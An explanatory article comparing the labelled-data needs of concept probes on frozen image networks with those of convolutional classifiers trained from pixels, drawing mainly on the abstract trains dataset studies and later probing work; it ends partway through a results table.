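# How many labelled examples concept readers on frozen networks need, compared with classifiers trained from raw data

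## What is being compared?

A concept reader is a small classifier that predicts a human-defined concept, such as "this train has a passenger car", from the internal activity of a neural network already trained for another task. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make neural networks understandable to people, build these readers to find out what a network represents about its inputs. For some concepts, readers also reach a given accuracy with far fewer labelled examples (pictures paired with the correct yes-or-no answer) than an image classifier that starts from random weights and learns the concept from pixels.

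How big the saving looks depends a good deal on what one counts and where on the curve one looks.

### One picture, two routes to an answer

The comparison is easiest to follow with pictures of trains. *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020) released 500,000 computer-generated pictures, each 152 by 152 pixels, for testing explanation methods. Each picture shows a locomotive pulling one to four wagons in front of a fragment of a photograph. The wagons differ in length, walls and roof, and many carry geometric shapes. The generator also shifts and tilts the train and leaves out up to a tenth of the train's pixels. A picture "has a passenger car" if at least one wagon contains a circle. Recognizing this is a little harder than looking for circles, because the wheels are round too.

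A computer represents the picture as a list of 69,312 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. A convolutional network, the usual kind of network for images, passes this list through a chain of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The early layers slide small filters across the picture and respond to local patterns such as edges. The later "dense" layers are made of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it, and the result for a given picture is the unit's activation. Training starts with random values for all the weights and adjusts them until the last unit's output agrees with the labels.

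A frozen network is a trained network whose weights stay fixed from then on. Pictures go in, activations come out, and nothing inside changes.

In their 2021 conference paper *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three networks on the train pictures, each to recognise one type of train. The first network learned from 25,000 pictures labelled only "type A" or "not type A". A train belongs to type A if it has both a passenger car and a wagon with doubled walls, or if all its wagons are empty. No label marked which trains had passenger cars. But a circle in a wagon can help determine whether a train is type A, so one might expect the network's activations to contain some information about such circles.

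Suppose someone wants a classifier for "has a passenger car" and has a few hundred pictures with that label. There are two obvious ways to build it.

One approach is to ignore the existing network and train a classifier from pixels. This classifier is a new convolutional network that takes the pixels x, and training adjusts all its weights until its output matches the new labels.

The other is to run each picture through the frozen network, write down the activations, and train a small classifier on those. If f(x) stands for the activations that the frozen network produces for picture x, and g for the concept reader, the prediction is

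g(f(x)),

and training adjusts only g. (A third route, fine-tuning, unfreezes f and continues training its weights on the new labels.) Strictly, f(x) is not the network's final verdict on the train but the activations at whatever units the researcher chooses to read. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, make the choice explicit by writing f with a subscript u for the selected units. The reader's training set then consists of pairs: the activations for a picture, and the concept label for the same picture.

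The concept reader and the classifier trained from raw data learn from the same labelled images, but the classifier receives the pixels and the concept reader receives the frozen network's activations. The concept reader's input is not especially short. For the type A network, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took 10,480 activations from the dense layers.

The reader's label count covers only the concept labels, not the 25,000 "type A or not" labels used to train the frozen network. Leaving those out is fair if the network already exists, as it normally does when the goal is to explain it. It would be quite misleading if somebody had to train the network just to read one concept from it.

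### What the small classifier can be

The simplest reader is a single linear unit. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total clears a threshold:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ + b > 0,

where the a's are the activations, the w's the weights and b sets the threshold. Fitting such a unit in the standard way is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The unit's limits are easy to state as well. Imagine one activation that is high when the first wagon holds a circle and another that is high when the second wagon does. A weighted sum handles "at least one of the two" without trouble: give both the same positive weight and set the threshold low. No choice of weights will give "exactly one of the two", since whatever lets either activation alone pass the threshold will let both together pass it.

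A small multilayer network removes this limit by forming intermediate sums first. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used both a single unit and a reader with layers of 10, 5 and 1 units. In their first test, they trained their readers on 800 pictures, far fewer than the number of adjustable values in either design. With 10,480 inputs, the single unit has 10,481 such values and the three-layer reader has about 105,000.

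A third kind is an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of tests, such as whether activation number 4,012 is above 0.3, and ends in a score. Training adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the ensemble's answer is based on the sum of their scores. The 2025 comparison by de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues includes one such ensemble, LightGBM, along with two linear readers and two small neural networks, one of which also searches for the most useful units to read.

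Researchers disagree about whether concept readers should be linear or more complex. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite argue that linear combinations are generally not enough for the concepts people define, while others recommend using only linear readers. One concern is that complex readers might compute the concept themselves, in which case their success would be weak evidence about the frozen network. This concern matters less when counting labels, because a reader that does some of the computation itself still saves labels if it reaches the same accuracy with fewer of them.

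The practice goes back at least to Alain and Bengio (2016), who in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image networks to predict the networks' own classes. They compared these "probes" to thermometers placed at many points without disturbing what they measure. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for example images of a user-chosen concept, as few as 30 in some tests, from those for random images. They called the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary the concept's "activation vector".

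The frozen network is also called the "main network", "original model" or "probed model", and the reader is also called a "probe" or "mapping network".

### Reading the saving off a learning curve

A learning curve plots accuracy (or error) on new pictures against the number of labelled training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over all the training sets of a given size that one could have drawn. Averaging matters most when the training set is small, because one lucky or unlucky draw of 50 pictures can shift the result a lot. In practice, researchers repeat the experiment with different draws, 20 times in the 2021 train study and 5 times in the 2025 one. Many people also use "learning curve" for a plot of progress during a single training run against the number of passes through a fixed training set, which does not show how many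 labels a method needs.

The label count on the horizontal axis should include the validation set, the labelled pictures researchers hold back to decide when to stop training or which design to keep. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite set aside 20% of the available data for this, so a budget of 1,000 labels leaves 800 for fitting weights. Researchers also need to choose the design again at each size. Viering and Loog point out that the best settings can depend strongly on the number of examples, so a learner tuned only once gets a worse curve than it would if retuned at each size.

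With two curves on one plot there are two ways to compare them. The first is vertical: pick a number of labels and compare accuracies. The second is horizontal: pick an accuracy and compare the numbers of labels. The horizontal comparison gives the label ratio,

label ratio at accuracy a = (labels the classifier trained from pixels needs to reach a) ÷ (labels the reader needs to reach a).

A ratio of 4 means the reader needs a quarter as many labels as the classifier. The invented figures below show how much the results of the two comparisons can differ.

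| Labels | Reader on activations | Classifier trained from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 200 | 92.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| 800 | 94.5% | 90.0% |
| 1,600 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| 3,200 | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| 6,400 | 95.3% | 97.0% |

At 1,600 labels the reader leads by only one point, 95% to 94%, but it had already reached 94% with 400 labels. The classifier trained from pixels needed 1,200 more labels to reach that accuracy, so the label ratio is 4. Where a curve is steep, a large gap in accuracy can correspond to a small label ratio. If the classifier trained from pixels had jumped from 60% at 100 labels to 90% at 150, the table's top row would still show a gap of 30 points, but the label ratio at 90% would be only 1.5.

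The label ratio also depends on the target accuracy. In the table it is 8 at 90% accuracy, 4 at 94% and 2 at 95%, and it is undefined at 97%, which the reader never reaches. A claim that readers need "eight times fewer labels" is therefore incomplete without a stated accuracy. The curves cross between 3,200 and 6,400 labels, and beyond that crossover the classifier trained from pixels is more accurate. Summarising each curve in one number does not help either. Viering and Loog note that the area under a learning curve, a popular summary, treats all sample sizes as equally likely and cannot distinguish methods whose curves cross.

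In the horizontal comparison, a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in the number of labels where a curve is nearly flat. If the reader's invented accuracies were all half a point too low, it would really reach 95% at 800 labels instead of 1,600, and if they were all half a point too high, it would not reach 95% anywhere in the table. Label ratios are therefore much less reliable near a reader's ceiling than on the steep part of its curve.

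Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, argue for the horizontal comparison because it fixes what counts as solving the task before anyone looks at the data. They measure the smallest number of examples at which the expected loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) falls to a chosen level. In one experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier needed 31,936 labels to reach a loss of 0.1 from raw pixels. It needed only 3,395, about a ninth as many, when its input was activations from the last hidden layer of a small convolutional network trained beforehand on photographs of objects and animals. The vertical comparison at 31,936 labels gives losses of 0.05 with the activations and 0.10 with pixels, which makes the same result look much less striking. Whitney and colleagues were comparing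 inputs for a classifier, not looking for the best possible network on pixels, so the ratio of 9 illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't estimate how many labels a concept reader saves compared with a strong convolutional network trained on pixels.

In the same experiment, the ranking of the inputs did change with the number of labels. A third input, the compressed code from a network trained to reconstruct the digits, gave the lowest loss of the three at 60 labels and the highest at 31,936. Someone who compared them only at 60 labels would have picked the wrong input for a large dataset. At 60 labels, though, none of the three was close to the target loss.

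### Why labels are the thing to count

A frozen network needs no further training, and a reader trains quickly. The main expense is labelling, because each concept needs its own labels. Labels for "has a passenger car" are no use for "has a long wagon", even if the pictures are the same. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) call data generally the major cost of this kind of work for this reason. With the invented figures above, someone who wanted 20 concepts at 90% accuracy would need 2,000 labels with readers and 16,000 with classifiers trained from pixels.

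People may have to check more pictures than the training set contains. Researchers usually balance the set, with as many pictures that show the concept as do not. If only one picture in ten shows a passenger car, collecting 100 positive examples means looking through about 1,000 pictures.

Experiments on the train pictures don't show how much work labelling takes, because the labels come with the pictures. The generator records what it draws, and logical definitions supply the rest, so each of the 500,000 pictures has 39 yes-or-no attributes, such as "has a passenger car". Researchers can therefore extend a learning curve as far as they like without labelling anything by hand. People have to label photographs one by one, and they make mistakes. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked the attribute labels in a well-known collection of bird photographs, they found that 18.2% of the labels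 for their chosen concepts were wrong, and they relabelled part of the collection before using it.

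## What did the direct comparison on train images find?

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared the two routes on the train pictures because their explanation method depends on readers that need few labelled pictures. The method combines a frozen network with an ontology, which is a set of logical definitions. Readers detect which concepts a picture shows, and a reasoning program then looks for definitions that lead from those concepts to the network's answer. For one picture, the program's justification was roughly that the train is long and is a freight train, so it is a long freight train, and long freight trains are type B. Every concept in such a justification needs its own reader. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore considered the method practical only if a reader needed fewer labelled pictures than a convolutional network trained for the same concept.

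They found that readers usually did need fewer. How many fewer is harder to say, because the paper gives no figure for it.

### The set-up

The comparison used the type A network described above and two more, networks B and C, each trained on 25,000 pictures to recognise its own type of train. A type B train either carries passengers (it has a circle in a long wagon, or circles in two wagons) or is a long train with at least two wagons carrying other shapes. A type C train has an empty wagon and either has both a wagon carrying circles and a wagon carrying other shapes, or has no long wagons and at least one loaded wagon. All three networks classified about 99% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. Their designs differed, but each had convolutional layers followed by dense layers and a single output unit.

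The readers received every activation that enters or leaves the dense layers, roughly 10,500 numbers for each network.

In a preliminary experiment, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained readers for eleven concepts on each network, using 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation. For the direct comparison, they chose the four concepts per network that the readers had predicted most accurately among the "relevant" ones, roughly those that can help determine whether a train belongs to the network's type. "Has a passenger car" was not among the eleven, so the comparison has no curve for it.

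For each of the twelve pairs of network and concept, the authors trained readers and convolutional networks on sets of different sizes, up to about 1,000 labelled pictures. They held back a fifth of each set for validation, tested on 1,000 other pictures and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. Half the pictures in each set showed the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The researchers used the validation pictures to choose between their two reader designs and among 22 convolutional networks, all similar to or simpler than the frozen networks. Training stopped after 15 rounds without improvement for a reader and after 30 for a convolutional network. Both used the same training algorithm and step size.

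### Readers were usually ahead, by an unstated margin

Readers were typically more accurate than the convolutional networks at the same number of labels, especially when labels were few. They also usually needed fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. The authors use the words "typically" and "usually" but don't discuss which concepts were the exceptions.

The evidence for this is twelve small plots, with accuracy running from 50% to 100% and the number of training pictures from 0 to 1,000. The paper prints no accuracies for the convolutional networks and no label ratios. It does give exact accuracies for the readers at one size, 800 training and 200 validation pictures:

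| Frozen network | Concept | What the picture must show | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has a freight wagon | A wagon with shapes other than circles | 93.7% |
| A | War train | A wagon with circles and a wagon with doubled walls | 97.2% |
| A | Empty train | Only empty wagons | 99.4% |
| A | Has a reinforced wagon | A wagon with doubled walls | 99.5% |
| B | Has a freight wagon | As above | 96.8% |
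| B | Passenger train | Circles in a long wagon or in two wagons | 94.9% |
| B | Long train | Two long wagons, or three of any length | 96.7% |
| B | Freight train | Two freight wagons | 95.2% |
| C | Has a freight wagon | As above | 94.6% |
| C | Rural train | An empty wagon, a loaded one and no long ones | 98.2% |
| C | Mixed train | A freight wagon, a wagon with circles and an empty one | 94.8% |
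| C | Has a long wagon | A long wagon | 98.1% |

The average is 96.6%. For comparison, the frozen networks reached about 99% on their own types, but with 25 times as many labels.

"Has a freight wagon" appears three times, so the twelve plots cover only ten different concepts. A convolutional network trained from pixels doesn't use the frozen network, so its task is the same in all three freight-wagon plots. The concept readers' task changes with the frozen network, and their accuracy varied by three points between networks. This difference is probably real, because a single measured accuracy near 95% on 1,000 test pictures has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and averaging over 20 repetitions reduces it further. Passenger trains and mixed trains, by contrast, are practically level, and the 0.1-point difference between them in the table comes from rounding.

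These accuracies alone support the claim that 1,000 labels are enough to build a fairly good reader for each of these concepts. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, the slides for a later talk by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, likewise summarises the result by stating that readers "require few labeled training data". Only the plots support the claim that readers need fewer labels than convolutional networks.

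Even if the plot could be read exactly, it would not be enough to determine some label ratios. Suppose a concept reader reaches 95% with 200 labels and the convolutional network is still below 95% with 1,000. The label ratio at 95% is then more than 5, but it could be 6 or 60.

Small differences in accuracy can matter when readers are used to generate justifications, because a single justification may draw on several readers. In the last experiment, the authors generated justifications for 1,000 pictures of each type, using readers restricted to selected units. For type A, all the justifications were correct in 85.5% of the pictures, even though three of the four readers were more than 99% accurate and the fourth was about 93%. The figures for types B and C were 94.2% and 90.6%. Anyone building such a system would want to know the label ratio at 95% or 98% accuracy rather than at 80%, but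 those levels are close to the highest accuracy many of these readers reached, where label ratios are least reliable.

### Do the readers respond to the right wagon?

A classifier can do well on test pictures for the wrong reason. For the concept "has a long wagon", a long wagon is 34 pixels long and a short one is 24. Each wagon has a one-in-three chance of being long, so trains with more wagons are more likely to include a long one. If wagon lengths are independent, the frequencies that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues published with the dataset imply that a classifier that ignored length and answered "yes" for any train with three or more wagons would be right about 63% of the time on a balanced test set.

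The reader's 98.1% is far higher than that shortcut could achieve, but there may be better shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Test accuracy can't rule them out, because the test pictures come from the same generator and contain the same correlations. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) raises a related worry about readers in general. Because a reader is trained separately from the frozen network, it may learn only a correlation between activations and concept, and the network may not use the same features for its own task.

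To check what the readers respond to, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used an occlusion test that Zeiler and Fergus had described in 2014. They covered part of a picture with a grey square, ran the altered picture through the frozen network, and passed the resulting activations to the reader. They repeated this with the square in different positions until it had covered every part of the picture. Mapping the reader's probability for the correct answer at each position shows which parts of the picture affect the reader's answer.

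The paper shows a few of these maps. In one, a reader on network A detects a passenger car, and its output drops when the square covers the first wagon, which carries a circle. In another, a reader on network B recognises a freight train with two loaded wagons, one carrying a hexagon and the other a diamond. A freight train needs two freight wagons, so hiding either should change the answer, and it does. The most telling example comes from network C, where a reader for "has a long wagon" was tested on a picture with two long wagons. Hiding one leaves the other in view, so the correct answer is still "yes", and the reader's output falls only when the square partly covers both.

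The authors then made 1,200 maps, one for each of the twelve contest readers on each of 100 pictures. They judged the maps by eye and could make precise sense of them, given the concept, for 94% of the pictures.

They call this strong evidence that the readers locate their concepts correctly, which seems fair for the examples they show. The 94% is harder to interpret because the authors judged their own readers and report no maps from deliberately faulty readers for comparison. Some maps also test very little. If every wagon is empty, covering one leaves the train empty, so a correct reader for "empty train" should produce a blank map. A reader that relied on some feature spread across the whole picture might produce the same map.

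All the readers in this occlusion test were trained on 800 pictures. The readers' lead over convolutional networks was largest with far fewer labels, and the paper reports no occlusion test for readers trained on so few. A reader trained on 80 pictures could well rely on cruder cues than one trained on 800 and still be more accurate than a convolutional network.

### How much of the lead comes from the design?

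The choice of concepts clearly favours the readers. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite kept the relevant concepts that readers had done best on, out of eleven, because their method needs only relevant concepts. But this left out "has an open-roofed wagon", for example, which readers could not extract from any of the three networks. The roof is visible in the picture, so a convolutional network could presumably learn to recognise it with enough labels, and might have done better than the readers on that concept.

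Choosing the concepts on which the readers did best doesn't guarantee a wide gap, however, because some concepts are easy for both methods. For example, an empty train has no shapes in any of its wagons, and a convolutional network may also need few pictures to learn that. A fairer test would have fixed the concepts before anyone trained a reader, or drawn them at random from the relevant ones.

Several of the chosen concepts are also very close to what the frozen network had already learned to recognise. A train is type A exactly when it is a war train or an empty train, so using network A's output to identify empty trains would give wrong answers only for war trains and when the network made one of its occasional mistakes. A rough calculation from the generator's published frequencies suggests that around one in eight non-empty trains is a war train. The output alone would then score a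 little over 90% on a balanced test set, without any empty-train labels. The reader can easily recover this output because it receives the activations from which the network computes it.

The same is true, to varying degrees, of war trains in network A, passenger trains in network B, and rural and mixed trains in network C. Each of these concepts is enough on its own to determine the train's type. For these five of the twelve pairs, the reader starts with an answer the network has already partly worked out, using 25,000 training labels that the comparison does not count. This can't fully explain the results, though. "Has a reinforced wagon" is only part of the definition of a war train, yet its reader was the most accurate of all, while the reader for passenger trains was the least accurate on network B.

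The convolutional networks had a disadvantage on small datasets because there were too few validation pictures to choose the best design reliably. With 100 labels, only 20 pictures are available for choosing among 22 designs, so each picture is worth five percentage points of accuracy. Suppose that one design would classify 80% of new pictures correctly and the other 21 would classify 70%. If the designs made their mistakes independently, the best one would be chosen only about one time in five. With 200 validation pictures, as in the largest datasets, it would be chosen nearly nine times in ten.

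Real designs make some of the same mistakes on the same pictures, so choosing between them is somewhat easier than this. Still, there were only two reader designs to choose from, which left less room for a bad choice. Having 22 candidates helps the convolutional networks when there are enough pictures to tell the designs apart, but may help little when there are not. Part of the readers' lead at the left edge of the plots could therefore come from poor choices of convolutional design rather than difficulty in learning from pixels.

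Someone who really has only 100 labels also has to use them to choose a design, so it is realistic to require this in the comparison. But there are better ways to choose. Cross-validation splits the labelled pictures into, say, five parts and holds back each part in turn, so every label helps both to train the candidate designs and to compare them. Another option is to choose a design in advance, based on experience with other small collections of pictures.

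Augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the labelled pictures, could also have helped in training the convolutional networks, but the paper does not mention using it. A mirrored picture of a mixed train still shows a mixed train, so one label can serve for two pictures. The paper also did not compare the readers with a fine-tuned copy of the frozen network.

The readers received all of the roughly 10,500 activations, useful or not, and some of them improve when given only selected units. On network C, a reader for mixed trains reached 97.5% accuracy with 14 selected units, against 94.8% with all of them. On network A, accuracy for war trains rose from 97.2% to 99.3% with four units. For most of the other concepts the selection changed little, and for a few it lowered accuracy by up to a percentage point. The selection used the same 800 training and 200 validation pictures, so it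 required no extra labels. The curves in the direct comparison may therefore understate what readers can do, at least for some concepts at the larger training-set sizes.

These points make it unsafe to claim that the saving would be the same size elsewhere, but they don't overturn the finding that, for concepts like these, concept readers need fewer labelled examples than classifiers trained from raw data.

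The plots also stop at 1,000 pictures, and the result may change with more. The frozen networks are convolutional networks trained from pixels, and with 25,000 labels each they reached about 99% on types that combine the concepts being compared. A convolutional network with 25,000 labels for "has a freight wagon" would probably also reach about 99%, above the 93.7% to 96.8% that readers managed with 1,000. The readers might improve with more labels too. Either method could be ahead at 10,000 labels, and the comparison doesn't show which.

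All twelve curves come from one picture generator and three networks trained on its output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that their experiments benefited from a controlled environment and expect things to be harder outside it. De Sousa Ribeiro's master's thesis at NOVA University Lisbon, *Neural and Symbolic AI* (Ribeiro, 2021), applies the same method to two image classification problems instead of one.

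## How many labels do readers need on other images and networks?

The 2021 comparison used one picture generator and three small networks. In 2025, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained readers on a wider range: eight frozen networks and six image collections, five of them photographs. They did not train convolutional networks this time, so the study shows how few labels readers can work with, but not how many fewer they need than a convolutional network.

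### Eight networks and 64 concepts

The frozen networks had from about 420,000 to 86 million weights. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the concepts directly from the pixels.

| Images | What the frozen network recognises | Its accuracy | Example of a concept | Linear classifier on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 84.2% | Furry | 59% |
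| DeepFashion | 12 kinds of clothing | 59.6% | Hooded | 58% |
| Places365 | 365 kinds of scene | 54.7% | Dog | 63% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 200 species | 85.8% | Yellow belly | 63% |
| German traffic signs | 43 signs | 98% | Triangular | 84% |
| Trains (three networks) | Type A, B or C | 99% | Has a long wagon | 52% |

The researchers chose half of the 64 concepts at random and used all eleven train concepts from the 2021 paper, including those that readers had done badly on. This avoids one objection to the earlier comparison, which used only the readers' best concepts. They trained each reader on a balanced set of pictures, holding back a quarter for validation. The label counts below include the validation pictures.

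The published curves average over concepts and over several layers of each network. For birds and ImageNet, each test used only 100 pictures, so a single measured accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The averages are much less noisy, but they can hide concepts that need several times as many labels as the typical concept.

### Most of the accuracy comes with the first 200 labels

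For concepts relevant to the network's task, accuracy rose quickly and started to level off at around 200 labels. With 250 labels, readers averaged 97.3% of the best accuracy measured at any training size. Irrelevant concepts needed more labels and reached clearly lower accuracy.

The 97.3% figure makes the curve look a little flatter than it is. Suppose a reader's best accuracy is 90%. With 250 labels, its accuracy would be 87.6%, so it would make about a quarter more errors. Since guessing gives 50%, it would have covered 94% of the distance from guessing to its best accuracy. If a justification relies on four such readers whose mistakes are independent, all four would be right on 59% of pictures, compared with 66% at their best accuracy.

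More labels could raise accuracy above the best level measured, since accuracy was still rising between 500 and 1,000 labels for most kinds of reader. The largest training sets had 1,000 pictures, or fewer for ImageNet and the birds, where labelled examples ran out.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also report the 250 labels as about 0.8% of the frozen network's training data. That percentage depends mostly on the size of the training set, since 250 labels are 1% of 25,000 pictures but 0.025% of a million. The absolute number is more useful for planning a labelling job.

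### Regularised readers did better

A linear reader with 200 labels and thousands of activations has far more weights than examples. Many different sets of weights then fit the training pictures perfectly, and most of them work poorly on new pictures because they rely on activations that happened to agree with the labels in that one sample. Regularisation makes such solutions less attractive by adding a penalty for large weights. One of the two linear readers in the study, the ridge classifier, minimises

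Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·aᵢ − b)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²,

where yᵢ is +1 if picture i shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't, aᵢ is the list of activations, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used the validation pictures to choose α from nine values between 0.01 and 100.

The other regularised reader is the mapping network, a small neural network with ten hidden units. Its penalty is λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, with λ = 0.001. To compare this with the ridge penalty, suppose the data alone would set a single weight w to a nonzero value u, with a loss of (w − u)². The ridge penalty shrinks the weight to u/(1 + α), but never to zero. The absolute-value penalty moves it towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if u is within λ/2 of zero. A reader with this penalty can therefore leave most of its inputs unused.

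Both regularised readers did better on average than the other three. With the largest training sets, the mapping network was significantly more accurate than every other reader on all eight frozen networks except the one for scenes. The study shows the gain only as curves and gives no figures for the accuracy gained or the labels saved.

It is also hard to tell how much of the mapping network's lead comes from regularisation. The mapping network discards the units it finds least useful and can pick units from several layers, while the other readers get one layer at a time. The plain neural network has the same shape but lacks these features. The significance test covers the largest training sets, but regularisation should help most with the smallest.

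Ridge improved the least when the number of labels rose from 500 to 1,000. It may have already extracted most of the available information, or a weighted sum may not be able to do better on these concepts.

### Wrong labels cost accuracy, and one-sided errors cost more

The researchers also flipped a random share of the training labels, using 500 labels per reader where that many were available. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced accuracy by 9.3% in relative terms, for example from 90% to about 82%. Above 30%, accuracy fell much faster.

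A short calculation shows why readers can tolerate random errors at all. Let η be the probability that the concept is present, given the activations. If each label flips with probability p, the probability that the label reads "present" becomes

p + (1 − 2p)η.

This is above one half exactly when η is, provided p is below one half. Random flips therefore don't move the best boundary, and a reader could still find it with enough labels. But the flips shrink the contrast between the two groups to 1 − 2p times its original size. As a rule of thumb, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 2.8 at 20% flipped labels and 25 at 40%.

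By that rule, 500 labels with a fifth of them flipped should be about as useful as 180 correct ones. Judging by the learning curve, this would lower accuracy by only a few per cent, but the measured drop was larger. One likely reason is that readers with thousands of weights can fit the wrong labels too.

Real labelling errors are rarely so evenly spread. In the original bird collection, 18.2% of the labels for the chosen concepts were wrong, and 93.4% of those errors marked a concept as present when it wasn't visible. The researchers' published counts imply that about a third of the "present" labels they checked were wrong, compared with fewer than 3% of the "absent" ones. For "white crown", more than half of the "present" labels were wrong.

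Training with these original labels reduced accuracy by 13.1%, although the share of errors was slightly lower than in the 20% test. One-sided errors shift the decision boundary. If a quarter of the pictures without the concept are labelled "present", a picture is more likely than not to get that label once η, the probability that it contains the concept, exceeds one third. The reader then learns to predict "present" too often, and more labels of the same quality won't correct this. With a fixed budget, checking the "present" labels would probably help more than adding pictures.

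The two losses are not perfectly comparable, because the 9.3% is an average over all the networks and the 13.1% is for birds alone. The researchers also describe training and testing with the original bird labels, so some of the 13.1% may come from wrong labels in the test set.

### Old pictures and larger networks did no harm

Researchers often train readers on pictures that the network was not trained on, because the network might respond differently to its own training pictures, and a reader trained on those responses could then fail on new ones. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on the traffic signs and trains by varying the share of the reader's pictures that came from the network's training set, from none to all. Accuracy hardly changed, and the slope of a line fitted to the results (−0.0041) was not significantly different from zero.

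This is useful where pictures are scarce, although reused pictures still need concept labels. But the frozen networks in this test classified 98% to 99% of new pictures correctly, so they can't have treated new pictures very differently from old ones. The clothing network, with an accuracy of about 60%, would have been a harder test, but the researchers couldn't run it because that network's training had used all the available pictures.

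Larger networks have more activations, so a reader has more weights to fit from the same number of labels, which could make it less accurate. The researchers tested this by making larger and smaller versions of the sign and train networks and keeping those whose own accuracy stayed within 1.5% of the original. Reader accuracy rose by 1.8% on average at the largest sizes, although the researchers had expected it to stay about the same or fall slightly. Shrinking the train networks lowered reader accuracy by 3.9%, perhaps because a small network has to represent several concepts with the same few units. The mapping network, which can look for units in other layers, was mostly unaffected.

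All of this was with about 500 labels. Whether extra activations are equally harmless with 50 is an open question.

### A linear classifier on pixels is a weak rival

The linear classifier in the table is the only one in the study that learned from pixels. The researchers used it to gauge how directly each concept shows in the image, and they don't report how many labels it was trained on. It scored 52% on the trains, barely better than guessing. A linear classifier gives each pixel position a fixed weight, so it can't track a wagon whose position changes from picture to picture. It scored 84% on traffic signs, probably because they fill most of the image and have standard colours.

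These figures show that the frozen networks contribute something, since most of the concepts are hard to read from pixels with a weighted sum. They give little indication of how a convolutional network would perform, because it can recognise the same pattern in different places. On traffic signs in particular, a convolutional network might need few labels, so the saving from a reader could be small. Of the six collections, only the train pictures have a convolutional network's learning curve for comparison.

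### Earlier attempts with 100 labels and with five

The idea that readers need fewer labels on a frozen network predates this study. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) used dSprites, a set of small black-and-white pictures of simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position. They trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the combination of shape and size, and neither made mistakes on test pictures. Their readers then used 100 labelled pictures, along with the activations for the unlabelled training pictures. The method, label spreading, passes labels from labelled examples to unlabelled ones with similar activations.

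The readers were accurate for the concepts each network had needed and poor for the others. A simple model that used only the predicted concepts agreed with the shape network on 100% of test pictures and with the shape-and-size network on 99.3%.

This test used only 100 labels, but it was an easy case because the first network had already learned to sort pictures by shape, and shape was the concept to read. If the network's activations form one tight cluster per shape, a few labels are enough to match each cluster to its shape. Kazhdan and colleagues chose 100 because it "worked well in practice" and left the effect of other label counts for later work.

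The readers needed many more examples for the bird collection, with 15 pictures for each of 200 species, or 3,000 pictures with 112 concept labels each. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of "present" answers that are right with the share of real cases found, was 86.3%. A network trained to predict the concepts, with labels for all its training pictures, scored 92%. That network also built on a pretrained one rather than being trained from pixels, but the gap suggests that these readers could have been more accurate.

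*Fast Concept Mapping* (Clay, König and colleagues, 2021) used as few as five labelled examples. Its frozen network came from an agent that was trained without labels, exploring a simulated 3D maze and receiving rewards for reaching situations it couldn't predict. The usual objection, that a reader benefits from thousands of labels used earlier to train the frozen network, therefore does not apply.

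The researchers built the reader without fitting any weights. For a concept such as "level door", a door with a yellow arrow, they ran five pictures through the network and noted which of its 256 units were active, typically about eight per picture. They counted how often each pair of units was active together and kept the ten most frequent pairs, weighted by their counts. For a new picture, they added up the weights of the active pairs and counted the concept as present if the total passed 20% of the maximum.

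For level doors, the researchers tried between one and 50 examples. One example was enough to do significantly better than guessing, and more examples helped. A classifier trained from pixels with several million labels was more accurate, but the researchers didn't train it with five or 50, so again we can't calculate the ratio of labels the two methods need. Concepts the agent had not learned to deal with, such as keys, remained hard to detect.

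The figure of five labelled examples is also somewhat too low, because choosing the number of pairs and the threshold takes more, as Clay and colleagues acknowledge. They found that settings chosen for one concept also suit the others, so someone who wants readers for many concepts needs the extra examples for only one of them.

### On newer vision networks, the choice of network matters more

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) includes accuracies for artificial concepts with invented names, such as "Smeek" and "Voop", at three training sizes. The table below gives averages over eight of these concepts, calculated from the published figures. Half of the labels in each training set were positive.

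| Frozen network | 200 labels | 400 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 89.7% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-50 (A1h) | 77.2% | 77.5% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-50 (TV) | 70.2% | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.0% | 66.0% | 69.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large, first training stage only | 53.9% | 56.4% | 56.1% |

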